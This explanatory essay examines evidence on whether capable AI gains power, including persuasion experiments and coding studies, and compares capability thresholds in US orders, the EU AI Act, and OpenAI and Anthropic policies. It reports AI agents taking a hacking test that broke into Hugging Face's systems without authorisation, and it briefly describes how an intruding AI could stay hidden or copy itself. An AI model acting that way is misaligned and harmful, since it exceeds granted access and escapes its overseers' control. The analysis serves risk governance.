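Giving away a few pence to help children isn't clearly against anyone's self-interest, and neither is changing one's mind about a policy, so the experiments don't directly test Narayanan and Kapoor's narrower prediction. They do refute the broad claim that AI can't outperform trained people at persuasion. A better test of the narrower prediction would be whether AI can persuade people to hand over their savings or let a stranger into a secure building. The results still make that prediction less plausible, because someone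 who is better at persuading people to give to charity may well be better at defrauding them too.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, and 2,782 from the first three experiments rated the same political positions. A median of ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

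Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that a persuasive system still has to reach people. Their participants had agreed to take part in paid studies and chatted for a median of 14 minutes, whereas most voters would ignore a long political message from a stranger. Distrust of mach
ine-written arguments may be a weaker obstacle than expected, since earlier research has not found that labelling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive.

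When persuasive AI brings power, Hackenburg and colleagues expect much of it to go to people. Rich campaigns and governments could use the best systems to influence the public, or the companies that build the systems could decide which positions the systems will argue for. A small charity could also gain if good persuasion became cheap.

### From code to access

Programming is another field where we can compare what AI helps people do with the results. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Downloads didn't rise to match.

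A likely explanation is that writing code is only one part of producing software that people want. Somebody also has to decide what to build, test it and persuade others to use it, and users have limited time for new programs. Downloads are an imperfect measure, because they miss software that companies write for themselves, and useful programs may take years to find an audience. Still, anyone who looked only at coding activity would have greatly overestimated the effect on what people used.

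Hacking affects the world more directly, because a successful attack doesn't need customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their capability gave them access that nobody had authorised.

This kind of access is an opportunity, and the system's owner can take it away. A company that discovers an intruder can change its passwords, repair the flaw and restore damaged files, and the developer can shut the agents down. An intruder would gain lasting power only if it stayed hidden or obtained something that people couldn't easily take back, such as money in an account they couldn't freeze or copies of itself on computers they couldn't find. Even a short intrusion can do serious harm, for example by switching off a hospital's computers.

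### Performance, effects and lasting control

The findings about AI support different conclusions depending on whether researchers measured how well a system did a task, what happened in the world as a result, or who kept control afterwards.

| What the evidence concerns | People | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of a task | Scores on the Swedish and Finnish military tests | The Metaculus Cup win, opinion ratings straight after a conversation, and the rise in coding activity |
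| Effects in the world | Income | Donations to charity, software releases and downloads, and the Hugging Face breach |
| Control that lasts | Chief executives and elected politicians | No example in these studies |

The human evidence in the bottom row concerns control that depends on institutions. A mayor keeps control of a city's budget because officials, courts and the police accept the election result, and a chief executive who loses the board's support can quickly lose all control over the company. Ability helps people get these positions, but it isn't enough to keep them there. An AI system would need similar support from people, or some way of keeping control without it.

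The lack of an example of AI gaining power is only weak evidence that it couldn't happen. Until recently, AI systems could do little without close human supervision, so they had few chances to gain control of anything. The best measurement of how long AI's influence lasts is the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which short conversations between AI and strangers kept about 14% of their effect on political opinions. Millions of people now talk to the same chatbots every day, and these experiments didn't measure how months of such conversations affect their opinions.

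## Dangerous capability in law and company policy

Governments and AI companies have to decide which models need extra tests and safeguards before anyone has settled whether capable systems would gain power. Some of their rules select models by the harm they could do, much as Carlsmith selects tasks by the power they grant. Other rules select models by how much computing was used to train them, or by how they compare with rival models. Each kind of rule covers some models that the other would exempt.

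### Tasks that pose a serious risk

The closest legal parallel to Carlsmith's wording is in *Executive Order 14110*, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as, roughly, a large general-purpose model with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. It listed three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws; and evading human control through deception.

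Unlike Carlsmith's definition, the order didn't require a system to outperform the best humans. A model no better at chemistry than an ordinary chemist might still help a novice make a known poison, so it could have met the order's definition without having advanced capability. The examples about weapons and cyberattacks mainly concern harm that people would do with a model's help. The example about AI evading human control is closer to the subject of premise 5.

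The order separated what a model could do from its circumstances. A model qualified if people could easily modify it to perform the dangerous tasks, which would cover many models that refuse only because of their training. It qualified even if its developer had added "technical safeguards" against misuse. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the definition was about general ability.

The definition also required a model to have "at least tens of billions of parameters", which are the numbers that developers adjust during training. It therefore excluded smaller models, however dangerous they were.

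Officials can't tell which models perform well at dangerous tasks without testing them, so the order included a temporary substitute. It told the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for the models that companies had to report. Until the Secretary did so, companies had to report any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if they trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Counting operations requires no judgement about harm, but the threshold for biological models was 1,000 times lower, presumably because officials worried that even a fairly small one could help someone make a weapon. A concern about harm can therefore determine where the threshold on a neutral measure is set, just as METR's concern about AI research influenced its choice of tasks.

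President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records.

### Matching the most advanced models

The European Union's AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparing models, without mentioning power or harm. Under Article 3, in the European Commission's online text, they are capabilities at least equal to those recorded in "the most advanced general-purpose AI models".

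The definition still fails the test of changing the world while keeping the model the same. Suppose a model is the best available in March, and rivals release much better ones by September. Read literally, the definition no longer covers the older model, because that model no longer matches the most advanced ones. But if the model could help someone make a weapon in March, it can still do so in September.

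The Act introduces harm in the next step, Article 51, which classifies any general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities as a model "with systemic risk". This is a risk, specific to such capabilities, that significantly affects the EU market because the models reach so many people or could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, rights or society. In Recital 111 of the Act's preamble, lawmakers justify this classification with another bridging premise, that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities".

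Article 52 lets a developer argue that its model, despite having high-impact capabilities, "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer has to provide the evidence, and if it doesn't persuade the Commission, the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk.

Comparing a model with the best ones takes a lot of work, so the Act presumes high-impact capabilities if training used more than 10^25 operations. Recital 111 calls computation "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Its great advantage is that a developer can estimate it with a pencil. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text, this gives:

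6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

This model would be just over the EU's threshold but far below the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order. The EU also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so the model's total under the EU's rules would be somewhat higher.

Technical progress makes any fixed threshold less accurate. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of ability every year (an invented rate), after three years developers could match a model that takes 10^25 operations today with only 1.25 × 10^24, and the presumption would miss it. Meanwhile, cheaper hardware lets more developers pass 10^25. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission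 hadn't committed to one. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note had made a review of the threshold one of the Commission's priorities for 2026. The version of the Act dated 27 July still uses 10^25.

The Act requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and the Commission says that updates are meant to ensure that the threshold still singles out the most advanced models. Raising it would do that, but would also release older models from the presumption, even if they were still as dangerous as when they came out. The existence of better models doesn't justify releasing the older ones, though better defences against them might.

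The Commission can also designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced ones. The criteria in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Annex 13*, include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the kinds of input and output it handles, such as biological sequences. They also include the number of users, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

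Access to tools and a large number of users are part of a model's opportunity, not its capability. A model can therefore meet the last criterion just because its developer signs up one more business. This makes sense if the concern is how far harm could spread, since a fault in a model that 10,000 companies rely on could affect all of them. But "systemic risk" then depends on ability, opportunity and harm, and two models could qualify for different reasons. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act makes systemic risk "a flexible yet uncertain legal category".

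### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI and Anthropic have set their own thresholds and require stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. Both define the thresholds by the harm a model makes possible.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for hacking, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them "without human intervention", or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

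In August 2026, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, reports that the company reached this judgement after internal testing and assessment by experts. On 1 September, after further tests, Astra became the first model to be designated Critical. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026). The protections didn't lower the rating, which concerns what Astra could do without them.

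According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access". Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, describing the same ability without that condition. The condition makes the statement a claim about capability. Whether Astra actually gets the tools and access is a matter of opportunity, which OpenAI partly controls.

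### Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to get and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold, and it has treated later models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities.

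ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic changed its description of CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, in 2026. The earlier wording focused on helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a substantive change. But the new threshold looks harder to meet, because a model might help a team of experts a great deal without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

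This could matter for a borderline model. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card concluded that the related model Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which sounds fairly close to the earlier description of CB-2.

### What decides a case

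Nobody can test these thresholds directly, because that would mean making a weapon or attacking a hospital, so companies have to combine evidence about parts of the task. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reports tests of whether the models could help people plan how to acquire biological weapons, solve virology problems, give dangerous help to experts who tried to get it, and evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

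Human trials are slower and more expensive than tests that a computer can score. MCNAIR, reviewing the public evidence on the later model Mythos 5.1, noted that Anthropic's negative CB-2 finding depended heavily on evaluations that need many hours of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May. If developers release models faster than people can run the trials, judgements about new models will rely increasingly on old tests or comparisons with earlier models.

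A model's classification may also depend on what a company does when it is unsure. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help, so it used stricter safeguards. OpenAI likewise acted before it was certain about Astra. Anthropic was less certain than before about whether Mythos 5 reached the CB-2 threshold, but still concluded that it did not. Two companies with the same test results could therefore classify a model differently if one required proof of danger and the other required proof of safety.

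According to *RSP Evaluations*, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 also puts less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on the overall risk. This avoids treating two nearly identical models very differently. But an overall judgement is harder for outsiders to check than a threshold with a published test.

### When the threshold moves

Trials that test whether a model helps people build weapons usually compare people who use the model with people who have only ordinary sources, such as the internet. The difference between the two groups' results is called uplift. Anthropic makes a similar comparison when it describes the uplift that Claude Sonnet 5 gives attackers "who otherwise lack the ability" to develop such weapons.

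Suppose people with only the internet get 20% of the steps towards a known weapon right, and people with the model get 50% right. The uplift is 30 percentage points. Then someone publishes a clear handbook online. In a new trial, the internet group gets 45% right and the model group still gets 50%, so the uplift falls to 5 points. The model gives the same answers as before, but it may now fall below a threshold for added ability because people without it have become more capable of making the weapon.

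Whether this is a fault depends on what someone has to decide. A company considering whether to release one model needs to know the uplift, because the handbook is available either way. A government that wants to know how many people could make the weapon should look at the 50%. Uplift becomes misleading when several companies each measure it against what the others already offer. Five companies could each correctly find that their own model adds almost nothing, even though the five models together make the weapon much easier to build than it would be without any of them.

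Better defences can also raise the capability needed to meet a threshold. If everyone had a vaccine against a virus, helping someone spread it would no longer risk a catastrophe, so this help would not count towards CB-1. Similarly, if Astra and its successors found most of the flaws in important software and the owners repaired them, the well-protected systems of 2028 might withstand Astra's attacks. Astra could then stop meeting the Critical definition without changing. A lower rating would be reasonable if every important system had been repaired, but much less so if thousands of hospitals were still using the old software.

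Companies could keep the threshold from moving by tying it to a date, as Carlsmith does with "today's world", but it might eventually describe a danger that no longer exists.

### The errors of each kind of rule

Carlsmith doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and a threshold based on training compute is neither necessary nor sufficient. The table compares two rules. One covers every model trained with more than 10^25 operations, without the EU's exceptions, and the other covers every model able to cause serious harm.

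| Model | Example | Computing rule | Harm-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and harmless | Restores damaged films | Covers it unnecessarily | Exempts it if the tests are accurate |
| Large and dangerous | Breaks into well-protected banks | Covers it | Covers it if testers find the ability |
| Small and dangerous | Designs harmful viruses | Misses it | Covers it if somebody tests it |
| Small and harmless | Suggests recipes | Exempts it | Exempts it if the tests are accurate |

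The computing rule makes two errors that better measurement won't fix, because the amount of computation doesn't determine how dangerous a model is. The harm-based rule would classify all four models correctly if testing were perfect. But testers can miss an ability by giving a model poor tools, or overestimate it by using targets easier than real ones.

The best argument for the neutral rule is that developers can check it in advance. Recital 112 of the AI Act notes that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate the computing at the start. A company can therefore know that it will cross the threshold before it has a model to test, and it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing. The company and the regulator can also check the same records and should get about the same number. A harm-based rule leaves them more to argue about, but it is closer to what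 people worry about. It can exempt the film restorer, and it would still catch the virus designer if better algorithms cut the computing needed to train such a model tenfold.

A regulator can combine the two by using a neutral measure to decide which models to test for danger. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 models are above the computing threshold. Ten of these large models and ten of the small ones are dangerous. Tests identify 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flag 5% of harmless ones. The bottom row uses the further invented assumption that 30 of the small models are biological, including eight of the ten dangerous ones.

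| Rule | Models tested | Dangerous models covered (of 20) | Harmless models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover all large models | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Test all models | 1,000 | 18 | 49 |
| Test large models only | 50 | 9 | 2 |
| Test large models and small biological ones | 80 | about 16 | about 3 |

Testing every model catches the largest number of dangerous ones, but it takes 1,000 tests and flags more harmless models than dangerous ones, because dangerous models are rare. Testing only the large models takes fewer tests but misses more than half of the dangerous ones. Testing the small biological models as well catches most of the ones missed, provided that regulators have guessed correctly which kinds of small models are dangerous.

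Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required a company to report the results of any tests it had run on matters such as biological weapons, software flaws and self-replication if training its model took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models. The order did not treat a model as dangerous just because it passed the threshold.

Current US policy has no public trigger of this kind. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed in June, directs officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

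This threshold is power-based, since it selects models by their skill at hacking, but developers can't look it up. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the standards were still confidential, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted Astra for review. In mid-October, the public still didn't know which models the framework covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

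A government can keep its AI tests secret and still publish the criteria that trigger them. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long included public limits on encryption and computer hardware, so that companies know their obligations, while the government keeps its assessment methods classified. She suggests doing the same for AI, with a public screen based on computing or capability so that developers know when they face a review. A general benchmark index could serve as the screen, though a developer would learn its model's score only after training the model.

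Models that the screen leaves out are never tested. People familiar with the US plans told Politico that the vetting would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper software, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. If so, a cheap model built specifically for hacking would escape the classified tests, however good they were.
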